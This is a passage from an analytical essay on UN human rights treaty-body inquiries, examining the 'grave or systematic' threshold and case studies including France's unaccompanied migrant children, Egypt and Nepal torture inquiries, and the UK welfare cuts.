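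Chile was responsible on both grounds. The children's committee considered private homes to be state agents, because they were doing a job the state had delegated to them. It held that a government cannot shed its obligations by outsourcing them. It also found that the state had failed to oversee the homes, even though official bodies had repeatedly reported what was happening inside. Chile's National Human Rights Institute had recorded 34 cases of sexual abuse in a single year, across 20 homes in nine regions. Most of the children who reported abuse said they were still in contact with the abuser. In December 2016, only 164 of 1,334 children with physical or mental conditions that were difficult to manage had received any care from the public health network.

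The committee faulted Chile for inaction because it had duties to protect these children and had not taken timely and effective action, even though reports by its own executive, legislature and courts had made the situation clear. The failure was systematic because the problems had persisted for almost 40 years, whereas a single slow response by one official could be an accident.

The committee wrote of Chile's "inability and/or unwillingness" to act, so a lack of means was no defence. This seems harsh on a poor country, but less so on Chile, which had designed the system and decided how to fund it. The torture committee similarly holds that a practice can be systematic even when the government struggles to control it. Both committees are describing what happens to people in the state's care, and they can consider the government's difficulties when making recommendations.

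In the Manila inquiry, the committee applied similar reasoning to different levels of government. Philippine law had handed health services to local authorities, but the committee held that the national government remained responsible under the treaty. The national government had let the city's order stand for years.

Under the torture convention, violence committed by someone else can count as torture if an official consents to or acquiesces in it. The convention also requires states to investigate promptly whenever there are reasonable grounds to believe torture has taken place. A prosecutor who ignores such cases breaches that duty, but the failure to prosecute does not by itself prove that the torture occurred. The failure matters to an inquiry mainly because it shows that the people responsible can continue the practice without risk.

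### Forty cases in one province

Suppose that police in one province torture 40 detainees over two years. The victims were held in six stations and describe the same methods. Doctors' reports reach the provincial prosecutor and the interior ministry, but nobody is prosecuted. Assume that the information is reliable and that the state has accepted all six inquiry procedures.

| Committee | Is the threshold met? | Why |
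|---|---|---|
| Torture | Uncertain | The practice looks habitual and deliberate, but one province may not be a considerable part of the country |
| Women | Only if the violence discriminates against women | Sexual violence against women detainees, for example, would be both grave and systematic |
| Disabilities | Only if the victims are disabled people | Their convention protects them from torture, and the harm and the pattern are both clear |
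| Children | Only if the victims are under 18 | The harm is grave, and official inaction strengthens the case that it is systematic |
| Disappearances | No, on these facts | The police have not concealed what happened to the detainees |
| Economic and social rights | No | The covenant does not cover torture as such |

The committee that specialises in torture has one of the weaker grounds for acting. Its case depends largely on how much of the population lives in the province. If a third does, the committee could reasonably call the province a considerable part of the territory. If it is a remote district with two per cent, the senders would need evidence from elsewhere, or evidence that the same national police unit uses the same methods in other provinces. They would not need to prove all of this at the start, since the committee requires only well-founded indications before it approaches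 the government.

Prosecuting a few officers would not necessarily protect the state from a finding of systematic torture. Turkey reported hundreds of prosecutions, and the committee still made that finding. Convictions followed by a fall in new cases would be much better evidence that the practice was not habitual.

If there had been one victim instead of 40, the torture committee could not act at all. The children's committee could in principle open an inquiry into the torture of a single child, since its protocol also uses "or", but with limited meeting time it would probably prefer to handle the case as an individual complaint. If the police had taken the 40 people away and then denied holding them, the disappearances committee would have a strong case that the state was seriously violating the committee's convention, however small the province.

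### Are the terms too elastic?

A government could object that these definitions cover ordinary policy disputes. Almost every law is organised and has effects that are not random. National policies on schools, welfare or health affect thousands of people and will leave some of them worse off. A committee that finds a policy in breach of the treaty can therefore call the breach systematic with hardly any further argument. The definitions also set no fixed minimum for "substantial harm".

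Critics can point to Spain, whose government told the committee that 99.6 per cent of all pupils attended mainstream schools. Its Constitutional Court had ruled in 2014 that inclusive education was a principle and not a right, and that a boy with a serious disability would be better served by a special school. The committee still found a "structural pattern" of exclusion and segregation, and said that the court's rulings showed a lack of knowledge of the convention's principles. People who care about disabled children disagree about special schools, and the committee noted a perception that pupils, particularly girls, were safer from bullying there.

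The committee had good answers on the facts. The government's figure was a share of all pupils, so it would be high even if most disabled children were in special schools. It also counted children who spent their days in separate classrooms as mainstream. In Catalonia, 88 per cent of disabled pupils reportedly spent all their time in a special school. The dispute went well beyond teaching methods, since parents who refused the school assigned to their child could face prosecution for neglect, and the committee heard from some who had.

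Laws and policies can do more damage than individual officials who break the rules, so a definition of grave or systematic violations that exempted them would leave out some of the worst. CEDAW South Asia gives the example of a population control policy that leads to the sterilisation of a large group of indigenous women without their informed consent. A government should not be able to escape an inquiry into that because it was following a policy. A committee can investigate a policy only if it violates a right that the state agreed to respect, not merely because it is unwise, and even then the committee can only make recommendations.

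This reply works better for "grave" than for "systematic". When the violation is a law, the test for "systematic" excludes very little, and the main dispute is over what the treaty requires. The committees could reduce the problem by finding both elements wherever they can and giving separate reasons for each, as the children's committee did for Chile. The report on Spain describes frustration, isolation and suffering but does not explain whether these made the violations grave. Since the committees cannot enforce their findings, such gaps make it easier for a government to dismiss a report. Clear reasoning does not guarantee that a government will accept the findings, however. Disability Rights UK's *UN Committee slams government failure to address disability rights violations* (2024) recalls that the British government then in office dismissed the 2016 findings on its welfare cuts as soon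 as they came out.

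## How an inquiry runs, from first letter to final report

Once a committee has accepted information as reliable, the procedure is much the same under each treaty. The committee invites the government to comment and then decides whether to open an inquiry. If it does, it appoints one or more members to investigate, asks to visit the country, adopts a report and sends it to the government for a reply.

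Two cases show how long this can take. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Rapport sur l’enquête concernant la France menée au titre de l’article 13* (2025) covers France's treatment of migrant children who arrive without a parent or guardian. The other is the UN Committee against Torture's second inquiry on Egypt, which the committee summarised in its 2017 annual report.

| Stage | France (children's committee) | Egypt, second inquiry (torture committee) |
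|---|---|---|
| First submission from organisations | 4 November 2020 | March 2012 |
| Committee finds it reliable and invites comments | 5 March 2021 | November 2012 |
| Government comments | 29 September 2021 | 2013 |
| Committee opens the inquiry and asks to visit | Session of 31 January to 11 February 2022 | November 2013 |
| Government's answer about the visit | Agreed on 30 August 2023 | Never agreed; the committee went on without one in November 2014 |
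| Visit | 16 to 20 October 2023 | None |
| Committee adopts its report | January 2025; sent to France in March | Session of November and December 2015 |
| Publication | 16 October 2025 | 23 June 2017 |

Both cases took about five years, which is longer than the two to four years that ISHR gives as the average.

### Comments, appointments and the request to visit

The request about France came from two organisations, the French Council of Associations for the Rights of the Child and Kids Empowerment, acting through two lawyers. Four months later, the committee gave the government until 5 May 2021 to comment. France did not comment until the end of September. The committee waited for its response, though it could have proceeded once the deadline passed.

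Even a short delay can set an inquiry back by months because the committees meet so rarely. In the first Egypt inquiry, described in the UN Committee against Torture's *Summary account of the results of the proceedings* (1996), the government's comments were due on 31 August 1992 but arrived in October and November. The committee was about to meet, but the comments were not yet available in all its working languages, so it postponed the matter until April 1993.

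The treaties allow a committee to appoint a single investigator, but committees usually appoint two. For France, the children's committee chose Sophie Kiladze and Benoit Van Keirsbilck, and at the same session asked the government to cooperate and accept a visit. In the first Egypt inquiry, the torture committee took longer to request a visit. Its two investigators, Alexis Dipanda Mouelle and Bent Sorensen, spent about half a year on written questions to the government and material from three non-governmental organisations. They also met a human rights expert whom the government had chosen. The committee then requested a visit in November 1993.

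The state must consent to a visit, but no treaty sets a deadline for its answer, and France took more than eighteen months to agree.

### The visit and the report

Kiladze and Van Keirsbilck spent five days in France with one official from the UN human rights office. They met the junior minister for children and officials from the interior, foreign and justice ministries. They also spoke to judges and prosecutors at Bobigny, near Paris, to the border police, and to the organisations that had requested the inquiry. They inspected the area of Charles de Gaulle airport where the police hold people refused entry, saw informal camps at Calais and Grande-Synthe on the Channel coast, and talked to some of the children. The committee reported that every government institution it had asked to meet had cooperated.

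Under the protocol, investigators are supposed to report to their committee "urgently". The children's committee adopted its 18-page report on France fifteen months after the visit. It sent the report to the government and asked for a reply within six months. France replied by describing the steps it had taken, including decrees on the shelter and care of children without families, according to Scoop's *France Responsible For Grave And Systematic Violations Of Rights Of Unaccompanied Migrant* (2025), which reproduces the UN press release. The government's observations fill the 27 pages of the United Nations' *Inquiry concerning France conducted under article 13 of the Optional Protocol* (2025).

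The inquiry took 59 months from the first letter to publication. The committee spent about 25 of those months waiting for France's comments or for its consent to a visit, and slightly longer on its own work. The rest was mostly the period for France's final reply. A more cooperative government would have shortened the inquiry considerably, but it would still have taken close to three years.

The committees' procedures differ mostly in detail. The rules of CEDAW (2001) and the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2010) list the stages in the same order, under almost the same headings. The disappearances committee is the main exception, because a visit is its only form of inquiry and a government can apparently stop the procedure by withholding consent. The time for a reply also varies. An ISHR chart of the stages gives six months as the general deadline, which is right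 for the protocols, but the torture convention sets no deadline. In 1994 the torture committee gave Egypt eleven weeks.

### What the committee found in France

In France, local authorities called départements run child protection and decide whether a young migrant who claims to be under 18 really is. The committee learned that most of these decisions follow a single interview of about an hour, often with one interviewer and no guardian or lawyer present. Officials often decide by the person's appearance. They also use bone X-rays, which the committee considers unreliable, sometimes even when the person has conclusive identity papers.

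French law presumes that someone who claims to be a child is one, but only until the first decision. A person whom the département judges to be an adult can go to a children's judge, and the case may take eight months or longer. Meanwhile, the child protection services will not take the person in, and adult shelters often refuse because the person still claims to be a child. The committee found at least 350 people in this position living in tents or under plastic sheets in a Paris park.

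An official survey of courts in August 2023 found that judges overturn between 50 and 80 per cent of the age decisions that come before them, depending on the area. This figure covers only people who appealed, so it does not mean that most of the départements' decisions are wrong. In Lyon, 285 people had appealed and 82 per cent of appeals succeeded. In Marseille, 339 people had appealed and the rate was 60 per cent. The rate in Versailles was 57 per cent, but only seven people had appealed there, so presumably four succeeded.

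People with good documents, or with an organisation helping them, are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among everyone the départements turned away may be lower than among those who appealed. Nobody can calculate that rate, because the départements do not report how many claims they accept. The children's court in Bobigny had to count its own files by hand.

The figure is still strong evidence for the committee's main criticism. France leaves people without shelter while their appeals are pending, and in each of the four courts with published rates, more than half of the appeals ended with a ruling that the person was a child. Human Rights Watch points out that some of these rulings come too late to help because the child has already turned 18.

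The committee also found that conditions in the camps and on the streets amounted to degrading treatment, and that children there had no proper access to health care or school. Many of the children on the Channel coast were waiting for smugglers' boats to the United Kingdom. The police regularly cleared the camps and confiscated belongings, including identity papers. One monitoring group counted more than 1,226 evictions in Calais in 2021. The committee considered it arbitrary to hold unaccompanied children at Charles de Gaulle airport without looking for an alternative. According to border police statistics, the number of unaccompanied children held in waiting zones was already falling, from 104 in 2021 to 62 in 2023.

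On one allegation, the committee found evidence that France gave unaccompanied migrant children a lower standard of care than other children, in breach of the convention's ban on discrimination, but it could not conclude that the breach was grave or systematic. This may slightly reassure governments that worry the committees can stretch those words to cover anything.

French law also changed during the inquiry. On 7 February 2022, during the session at which the committee opened the inquiry, France adopted a child protection act that gave every self-declared child a right to emergency shelter before the age assessment and banned placing children in hotels. The committee welcomed the act but found that France had not fully implemented it. Departments were treating the hotel ban, which took effect in 2024, as inapplicable. In November 2023 one department, Ain, announced that it would stop taking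 in unaccompanied migrant children, but a court annulled the decision three weeks later.

### What stays confidential

Under the torture committee's rules, all documents and proceedings in an inquiry are confidential and all meetings about it are closed. Publication may lift the secrecy only in part. The UN library's catalogue lists the UN Committee against Torture's 21-page *Report on the inquiry into Egypt carried out pursuant to article 20* (2016) as restricted. The committee released a fourteen-paragraph summary in 2017, but the children's committee published its whole report on France.

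Governments see much more than the public does. In December 1993, during the first inquiry, Egypt asked for the investigators' progress report and received it, including its conclusions.

Confidentiality doesn't stop organisations from talking about the abuses themselves. A coalition that included Médecins du Monde and Amnesty International (2020) announced that it had sent the children's committee a separate report about children at France's borders. Organisations involved in an inquiry tend to be more careful. Alkarama, whose submissions led to the second Egypt inquiry, released its original report of March 2012 only after the committee published its conclusions more than five years later. It then released redacted versions of its supporting documents.

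Secrecy is meant to protect witnesses and to win the cooperation of governments, which may be more willing to let investigators in if they don't first have to answer a public accusation. In 1993 the torture committee told Egypt that the purpose of a visit was "not to accuse the State party" but to establish the facts together. Witnesses need protection most in torture cases, where they may still be in the custody of the people they accuse.

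The argument against confidentiality is that it removes most of the pressure on a government to cooperate. Between February 2022 and August 2023, French journalists and members of parliament could have asked why the government had not answered a request from the children's committee, but they had no official notice of it. Egypt had confidentiality in both inquiries and never agreed to a visit.

Witness safety is a good reason to hide names and testimony, but a weaker reason to hide an inquiry's existence, because the officials witnesses fear can learn of it from their own government. The disappearances committee announced its 2024 visit to Colombia in advance, which suggests that a committee can be open about its timetable and still gain entry. But perhaps only relatively cooperative governments accept visits on those terms, and three visits are too few to tell. A committee could also keep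 a request private for a fixed period, say six months, and announce it only if the government had still not answered. That would preserve most of the incentive to cooperate quietly while limiting delay.

### How Egypt avoided two visits

Egypt never formally refused a visit. When the torture committee first asked for one in November 1993, the government said it was entirely ready for consultations on a "framework" for it. The investigators sent proposals in January 1994, and the committee discussed them with Egypt's representative in April, but the government did not respond. The committee then set a deadline of 17 June and warned that it would continue the inquiry if Egypt refused or did not reply. Two days before the deadline, Egypt offered to send officials to Geneva instead. The investigators met them in November, and on the 14th the committee endorsed its conclusions without having visited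 Egypt.

A visit might have helped settle the main factual dispute. Most of the allegations concerned State Security Intelligence. The government said that the agency did not detain or question anyone and that its premises were administrative buildings. Non-governmental organisations consistently named the same premises as places of torture, and reported that the law on prisons exempted the buildings from inspection. During a visit, investigators could have looked for cells and prisoners.

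The committee wrote that without a visit it could "neither support the Government's position nor call into question the allegations". It nevertheless concluded that Egypt's security forces practised torture systematically, because many allegations from different sources agreed on the methods, the places and the agencies responsible. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the committee seems to have meant that it had no first-hand evidence for either side and would decide on the evidence it did have. The next section looks at how far agreement between allegations can be trusted.

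Egypt then tried to prevent publication. It argued that terrorist groups would read a published summary as support, and it repeated the argument in May 1996, after an attack in Cairo killed tourists that April. The committee published the summary anyway. One reason it gave was that Egypt had not used the chance to clarify the situation by accepting a visit.

The second inquiry went much the same way. In November 2013 the committee asked Egypt to receive two members, Domah and Felice Gaer. The government questioned whether Alkarama's complaint was admissible and again offered to send representatives to meet the committee. After a year the committee went ahead without a visit. By 2015 it had at least 146 individual allegations from Alkarama and reports by seven other organisations detailing 94 cases. It also had material from several UN bodies and the African Commission on Human and Peoples'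 Rights. This time the committee said it was an "inescapable conclusion" that torture was systematic.

Egypt replied in June 2016 that the allegations were hearsay, and that the committee should not have treated the government's silence about specific cases as proof. It accepted many of the recommendations but rejected others, including those to end incommunicado detention at once and to set up an independent authority to investigate torture.

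Egypt was right that silence alone is not proof. But its complaint about hearsay carries little weight, because the government had kept out the people who could have collected much of the evidence first-hand. The committee also had many sources besides Alkarama.

Egypt refused a visit, but the committee still made a finding against it and publicized it. The refusal may have made publication in 1996 more likely, but it also kept the findings general. Turkey accepted a visit, so the committee's members could report the dimensions of particular cells and ask the government to demolish them. The published summaries on Egypt contain nothing that specific, and a general finding is easier for a government to deny.

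### The cash shortage

The visit to France took place before the worst of the UN's financial crisis. Member states have been paying their contributions late, and the UN has no cash reserve to cover the gap. According to ISHR's *UN financial crisis* (2026), the treaty bodies lost 28 weeks of meeting time in 2025, or 30 per cent of the total. For the first time, the torture committee cancelled a session for lack of money, which postponed six country reviews and the consideration of 30 individual complaints.

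In June 2026 a secretariat official gave the committees' chairs even worse figures, saying that 40 per cent of meetings had been cancelled in 2025 and 43 per cent in 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). ISHR's figure for 2025 may count something different, since it is also given in weeks.

Country visits were disrupted at least as much. ISHR reports that the committees with powers to visit postponed half of their visits in 2025. The children's committee could not make its one scheduled visit, and two visits by the disappearances committee were delayed or cancelled. The Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which usually makes eight or nine visits a year, made four in 2025 and had made three by June 2026.

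Inquiries are especially exposed to such cuts. Committee members can draft questions to a government or discuss a text online, but they have to travel to inspect a camp or a police station. Amnesty International's *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint paper by several dozen organisations, explains that the formula the General Assembly adopted in 2014 to calculate the committees' budgets also leaves out inquiries, counting only state reports and individual complaints. Committees therefore have to find staff time for inquiries elsewhere even in a good year, and for 2026 governments cut 18 of the posts that support the treaty bodies, about 16 per cent. In Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), a group of organisations asked states to protect the money for country visits in particular.

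The shortage may also reduce the information that reaches the committees. The joint paper reports that 65 organisations took part in private briefings with the torture committee in 2025, down from 111 in 2023. Some of that drop must be due to the cancelled session.

It is impossible to say from outside how many inquiries the crisis has delayed, because the committees do not disclose which ones are open.

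### The women's committee in 2026

A committee can run more than one inquiry at a time, contrary to some advice for campaigners. No treaty sets a limit of one, and the torture committee has clearly run inquiries side by side. It opened its first Egypt inquiry in April 1993, seven months before it set out its conclusions on Turkey, and Dipanda Mouelle investigated both countries. The women's committee had several inquiry proceedings pending in February 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women Closes Ninety-Second Session*, though some of those may have been requests on which it had not yet decided. Campaigners therefore need not hold back a request because another inquiry may be under way, although the committee may take a long time to reach it.

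The women's committee has had very little time for this work. The UN cancelled the separate meetings of its working group on inquiries, so the group met during the committee's full sessions instead. The committee's October 2025 session was postponed to February 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women Opens Ninety-Second Session*. The committee then had to cancel its summer 2026 session, according to *Beyond the UN's walls* (2026), a statement by the women's rights organisation IWRAW Asia Pacific. The next session was scheduled for 5 to 30 October, and between the summer 2025 session and that date the committee met formally for only three weeks.

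The UN's summary of the February session does not describe the committee's changes to its inquiry rules. In June the secretariat told the chairs that the committee's members can now adopt online the lists of questions they send to governments, without waiting for the next session. A similar rule for inquiries would let the committee invite a government to comment, or appoint investigators, between sessions. In the France case, the children's committee opened the inquiry more than four months after receiving the government's comments, and a committee that meets once or twice a year could take much longer.

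## How committees check whether the claims are true

A committee running an inquiry depends on what people tell it, what the government lets it see and what others have already recorded, because it cannot summon witnesses, search buildings or seize files. In three inquiries, committees relied on these sources to very different degrees.

| | Peru | Nepal | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Torture | Torture | Disabilities |
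| Visit | Two weeks in 1998 | None | October 2015 |
| People the committee interviewed | No number in the published summary | None on the spot | More than 200 |
| Places of detention inspected | At least nine | None | Not relevant |
| Main evidence | Interviews, medical examinations and 517 cases put to the government | An organisation's interviews with 4,198 detainees, and UN reports | Laws, the government's own impact assessments and testimony |
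| Finding | Systematic torture as a method of investigation | Systematic torture, mainly in police custody | Grave or systematic violations through welfare cuts |
| State's answer | Disagreed, but reported reforms | Rejected the report, but agreed to its full publication | Rejected the findings and all 11 recommendations |

### Interviews and visits in Peru

The Peru inquiry began in April 1995 with complaints from Human Rights Watch. A coalition of about 60 Peruvian organisations soon sent more. They alleged that police and soldiers tortured people suspected of belonging to armed insurgent groups, and that police also tortured ordinary criminal suspects. According to the UN Committee against Torture's *CAT Article 20 Examinations Re: Systematic Torture* (2001), two committee members, Alejandro González Poblete and Bent Sørensen, visited the country from 31 August to 13 September 1998.

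In a private interview, a prisoner can talk without a guard listening, and the investigator can ask about details that a written complaint leaves out. But if an organisation introduces all the witnesses, the investigators will mostly meet people who allege torture, however rare it is. González Poblete and Sørensen met some people through organisations but picked some of the detainees at random. Earlier that year in Peru, the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, another body of experts, had also spoken privately with prisoners from the prisons' lists and with others chosen at random.

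Selecting detainees at random makes it hard to coach the witnesses. It could also give a rough estimate of how common torture is. But the committee's summary does not include how many randomly chosen detainees the members met or how many of them alleged torture, so readers cannot work out a rate.

Visits to places of detention let investigators check testimony against what they see there. A government has to consent to a visit, so it knows when the delegation will be in the country, but if it has promised free access, the delegation can arrive at a particular police station without warning. The police then have little time to move prisoners or clean up a cell. The summary on Peru does not make clear whether the police knew in advance which places the members would inspect.

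At the El Callao naval base, González Poblete and Sørensen found seven prisoners in soundproofed cells, six of them prominent insurgent leaders. The prisoners could not talk to each other or to the guards. The members concluded that this isolation amounted to torture, and they could observe most of the relevant facts directly. But investigators are very unlikely to witness a beating. They need testimony, injuries or records to establish what happened in an interrogation room the month before.

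### What a doctor can establish

Doctors on the Peru mission examined many of the people who alleged torture. In the great majority of cases, they found the allegations "consistent with the presence or absence of physical signs of torture".

That is weaker evidence than it may sound. The standard guide to such examinations is now the Istanbul Protocol, a manual written by a group of non-governmental organisations and medical experts. Sørensen described its final version to the committee in November 1999, more than a year after the Peru visit, according to a United Nations annual report. Under the protocol, a doctor grades how well each injury fits the person's account. "Consistent with" is a low grade, meaning that the alleged treatment could have caused the injury but so could many other things. Above it are "highly consistent", "typical of" and, for an injury that could not have come about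 in any other way, "diagnostic of". The doctor also assesses the psychological effects and considers all the findings together.

Many methods of torture leave no lasting marks, so the absence of scars does not clear the police. But if an allegation is consistent with either scars or unmarked skin, finding unmarked skin does little to test it. Even a "diagnostic" injury does not identify who caused it. Medical evidence is most useful when a doctor examines the person within days and the account is specific enough that the examination could contradict it.

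Official check-ups are often much weaker evidence. In Nepal, the UN human rights office found that police often insisted on staying in the room. Some doctors recorded fewer injuries than they saw because they feared reprisals. Police also brought detainees in groups to a doctor who only asked whether anyone was hurt. Medical certificates that record no injuries prove very little in such a system, and the torture committee recommended independent examinations under the Istanbul Protocol instead.

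### Official records

An official record is usually most convincing when it is evidence against the authority that kept it. In Peru, police registers and interviews with inmates showed that people could spend up to 35 days in police cells, and the police had no obvious reason to exaggerate how long they held people. The committee members considered two weeks in those cells inhuman and degrading, and anything longer torture.

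A register that shows everything in order is weaker evidence. The UN Special Rapporteur on torture reported that police in Nepal falsified dates of arrest to hide that they had held people beyond the 24-hour legal limit. If they released someone quickly, they often made no entry.

Statistics on discipline can show both that a state punishes abuse and that its officers commit it. Nepal told the committee that it had taken action against 375 police officers for violating the ban on torture and ill-treatment, and presented this as proof of zero tolerance. The penalties it listed for police were demotion, dismissal, suspension and loss of promotion or grade.

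The committee did not address all of Nepal's figures, though. The army reported 118 prison sentences for human rights violations and attached an outline of each case. The committee concluded that even when torture investigations succeeded, those responsible escaped criminal penalties. It may have had good reasons for discounting the army's list, which covered violations of all kinds, but its conclusions do not mention the list.

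### Nepal without a visit

The torture committee investigated Nepal without visiting it. It first asked the government for comments in April 2007, soon after a ten-year civil war ended, and received them two years later. It then appointed Felice Gaer and Luis Gallegos Chiriboga to investigate and proposed a visit from 1 to 15 July 2010. Nepal declined, saying the authorities were busy with the peace process and a new constitution. In November 2010 the committee decided to go ahead without a visit. It adopted its report in May 2011, and the United Nations published it the following year with Nepal's reply.

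The committee's most detailed evidence came from Advocacy Forum, a Nepalese organisation, and REDRESS, a group that helps torture survivors. Advocacy Forum had interviewed 4,198 detainees in 2010, and 19.3 per cent (about 810) alleged torture. No committee member took part in these interviews.

The sample was large but not random. Advocacy Forum worked in 57 places of detention in 20 of Nepal's 75 districts, and described the data as only suggestive of wider patterns. The rate ranged from 13 per cent in Kapilvastu district to 40.9 per cent in Dhanusha, so a different choice of districts could have produced a noticeably different national figure.

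This uncertainty matters less for the finding than it would for an estimate of how many people the police tortured. Even if half of the allegations were false, about 400 people in those 57 places would still have told the truth about a single year, and that many cases are hard to describe as a few isolated incidents.

The committee also had evidence from people who had been inside Nepal's police stations. The Special Rapporteur visited in September 2005 and concluded that the police and army practised torture systematically. The UN human rights office, which had staff in the country, reported 93 cases of torture and ill-treatment in 2009. Nepal objected that much of this came from the war and that the situation had since improved. The committee accepted that torture had become less common, but said that a practice can still be systematic even if it is declining.

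Nepal called the final conclusion "totally unfounded" and said the committee had relied merely on allegations, but it agreed to publication of the whole report. The public never saw the full report on Egypt.

### When accounts agree

As in the Turkey inquiry, the torture committee's findings on Peru and Nepal rest heavily on agreement between witnesses.

Agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when they could not have influenced each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a person inventing a story has a one in ten chance of naming the method of torture that other witnesses from the same police station describe. If three people invent their stories independently, the chance that all of them name it is one in a thousand. If they have all heard the same story, the chance is much closer to one in ten, and interviewing another thirty members of the group would add little. A committee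 therefore gains more from one witness with no link to the others than from many who share a lawyer, a cell or a political party.

The torture allegations against Peru were well supported. Committee members heard similar accounts from organisations, from lawyers and from detainees the members had chosen themselves. Judges and prosecutors also agreed that torture was widespread, although they worked for the state and had no reason to help insurgents. None of the many torture cases reported by organisations or in interviews concerned prisons under the Ministry of Justice, apart from some punishments under a former governor of one prison. People who only wanted to discredit the government would probably have accused the guards in those prisons too.

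The independent sources are harder to count for Nepal. The Special Rapporteur reported that 18.8 per cent of adults in police custody alleged torture in a period covering parts of 2008 and 2009, which is very close to Advocacy Forum's figure of around 20 per cent for 2009. Two separate surveys may have reached the same result, but the rapporteur may also have taken the figure from Advocacy Forum, in which case it adds the UN's authority but no new evidence. The committee listed the two figures in separate parts of its report and did not explain where the rapporteur's came from.

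### What committees infer from silence

Peru probably never gave a full answer on most of the 517 cases the committee sent it. For many, the government supplied no information or replied that it had nothing on file. For many others, it described the person's arrest and trial but did not mention the alleged torture. The committee treated the allegations as unrefuted and gave this weight when it found that torture was systematic.

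This is fair when the government has the evidence and the committee has asked a precise question. Peru knew who had been on duty and could have questioned them. One missing file might only reflect poor record-keeping, but hundreds of gaps suggest at least that nobody was investigating, and the convention requires states to investigate.

The inference is weaker when the allegation is general. In the Nepal report, the committee wrote that the government's replies were "insufficient to refute" the allegations of widespread torture. This standard effectively requires a state to disprove a pattern once the committee has credible reports of one. Nepal could answer a claim about one man in a police station, but it had no simple way to disprove a percentage from interviews it had not seen.

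*The Investigative Mechanisms* notes that the committee drew "adverse inferences" from Egypt's refusal of a visit, meaning it counted the refusal against the government. It was milder with Nepal, expressing regret that the government had not let it speak to detainees and officials directly. That seems right, because a refusal in the middle of a political crisis is weak evidence that the police were hiding something. The constitutional deadline Nepal cited was a poor excuse by itself, since it fell on 28 May, several weeks before the proposed visit. But the assembly missed the deadline, the prime minister resigned on 30 June, the day before the visit would have started, and the country had no effective government until the following February.

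### How sure a committee has to be

The torture committee can approach a government on "well-founded indications", which amount to suspicion. The disappearances committee needed only the same standard of evidence to take Mexico's case to the General Assembly.

UN commissions of inquiry, which the Human Rights Council sets up to investigate a particular country or conflict, normally use a higher standard and state it at the start of their reports. They need "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened, meaning a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, that would lead a reasonable and ordinarily careful person to believe it. This is still well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. A commission can meet the standard without entering the country. The commission on North Korea, which reported in 2014, relied on more than 80 witnesses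 at public hearings and over 240 confidential interviews.

The torture committee named no such standard in either the Peru summary or the Nepal report. In its conclusions on Nepal, it first wrote that the reports contained "well-founded indications" of systematic torture, then concluded eight paragraphs later that torture "is being systematically practised". It explained which failures led it to this conclusion, such as the lack of prosecutions, but not how certain it was. The disability committee was also vague in its United Kingdom inquiry, where it wrote of "reliable evidence" that the state had crossed the threshold.

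The evidence on both Peru and Nepal would probably satisfy a commission of inquiry. But a reader who sees only the findings cannot tell that the committee interviewed and examined people in Peru and relied on other people's interviews in Nepal. The committee could adopt the commissions' standard and name it in each report without any new powers, which would give governments a clearer test to argue about.

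### The United Kingdom's welfare cuts

In the United Kingdom, nobody disputed that the government had changed the benefits system, but the disability committee had to determine whether the changes violated disabled people's rights. Its members interviewed more than 200 people in October 2015 and collected over 3,000 pages of documents. In November 2016 the committee reported that changes since 2010 had violated the rights to live independently, to work and to have an adequate standard of living.

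Pring (2016) reported that the government dismissed the committee's conclusions and all 11 recommendations. The Conservative MP Pauline Latham wrote on her website that the government could not accept that there was evidence of grave and systematic violations, and that it thought the committee had failed to recognise progress in empowering disabled people. She added that the country could be proud of its record. Damian Green, the minister responsible for benefits, called the report "patronising and offensive" and objected that the committee measured success by the money going into the system rather than by disabled people's work and health. The government also said that it spent about £50 billion a year on supporting disabled people and people with health conditions. It later sent the committee 24 pages of formal comments, *Observations by the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern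 Ireland* (2017), which the UN library lists as restricted.

Citing the £50 billion or the general record does not refute the committee's main charge, because a government can spend a lot overall, or even increase spending, while taking support away from particular people. Green's objection is stronger, because a reform that moved many disabled people into good jobs could leave them better off despite smaller benefits. But he needed to show that the reforms produced those jobs, and a rise in employment during an economic recovery is not enough to show this.

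The committee clearly showed that the reforms caused some of the harm. When a government closes a fund or tightens the rules for a payment, it directly causes some people to lose money. The Independent Living Fund, which had helped severely disabled people pay for personal assistants, closed in June 2015. Its budget went to local councils and the devolved governments, and councils in England did not have to spend it on the same people. The committee also noted that several of the government's own impact assessments had predicted adverse effects on disabled people, so those effects are unlikely to be a coincidence.

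The case that the reforms caused wider hardship, such as poverty, isolation or worse mental health, is much weaker. These problems can follow a reform without resulting from it, especially in the years after a recession. To test whether a reform caused them, researchers would have to compare people who lost benefits with similar people who did not, or areas that introduced a change early with areas that introduced it late. Interviews cannot replace that comparison, partly because people the changes did not affect had little reason to talk to the committee.

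The committee criticised the government for never calculating the combined effect of its reforms on disabled people, which the government said it could not do reliably. In 2018 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, an official body, published such a calculation, estimating that households with a disabled adult and a disabled child would lose more than £6,500 a year by 2021–22 because of tax and benefit changes since 2010. So the calculation was possible, though the government's concern about reliability had some basis. The government had expected a new disability benefit, the Personal Independence Payment, to cut spending by a fifth, but in 2019 the Office for Budget Responsibility estimated that the benefit was costing more than its predecessor would have.

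The committee therefore had good evidence that reforms took support away from many disabled people, but much less evidence of how severe the overall consequences were. The loss of support may be enough for a violation of the convention, since governments are supposed to avoid such steps backwards unless they can justify them. It is also enough to call the violation systematic, because the losses came from national policy. Whether the violation was grave depends on the amount of harm, so that part of the finding is less secure.

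The UK's official monitors, its four equality and human rights commissions, also criticized the government. Writing together as the UK Independent Mechanism in *UN CRPD Committee inquiry into the UK under article 6* (2016), they told the minister for disabled people that the committee's conclusion concerned them and asked the government to "urgently reconsider" its response. Their annex cited an analysis by the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which had concluded that the government did not adequately consider how measures in its latest welfare act would affect disabled people. This makes it hard to dismiss the criticism as the work of foreign experts who misunderstood the country, though it does not prove how much harm the reforms did.

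### Can part-time experts establish facts?

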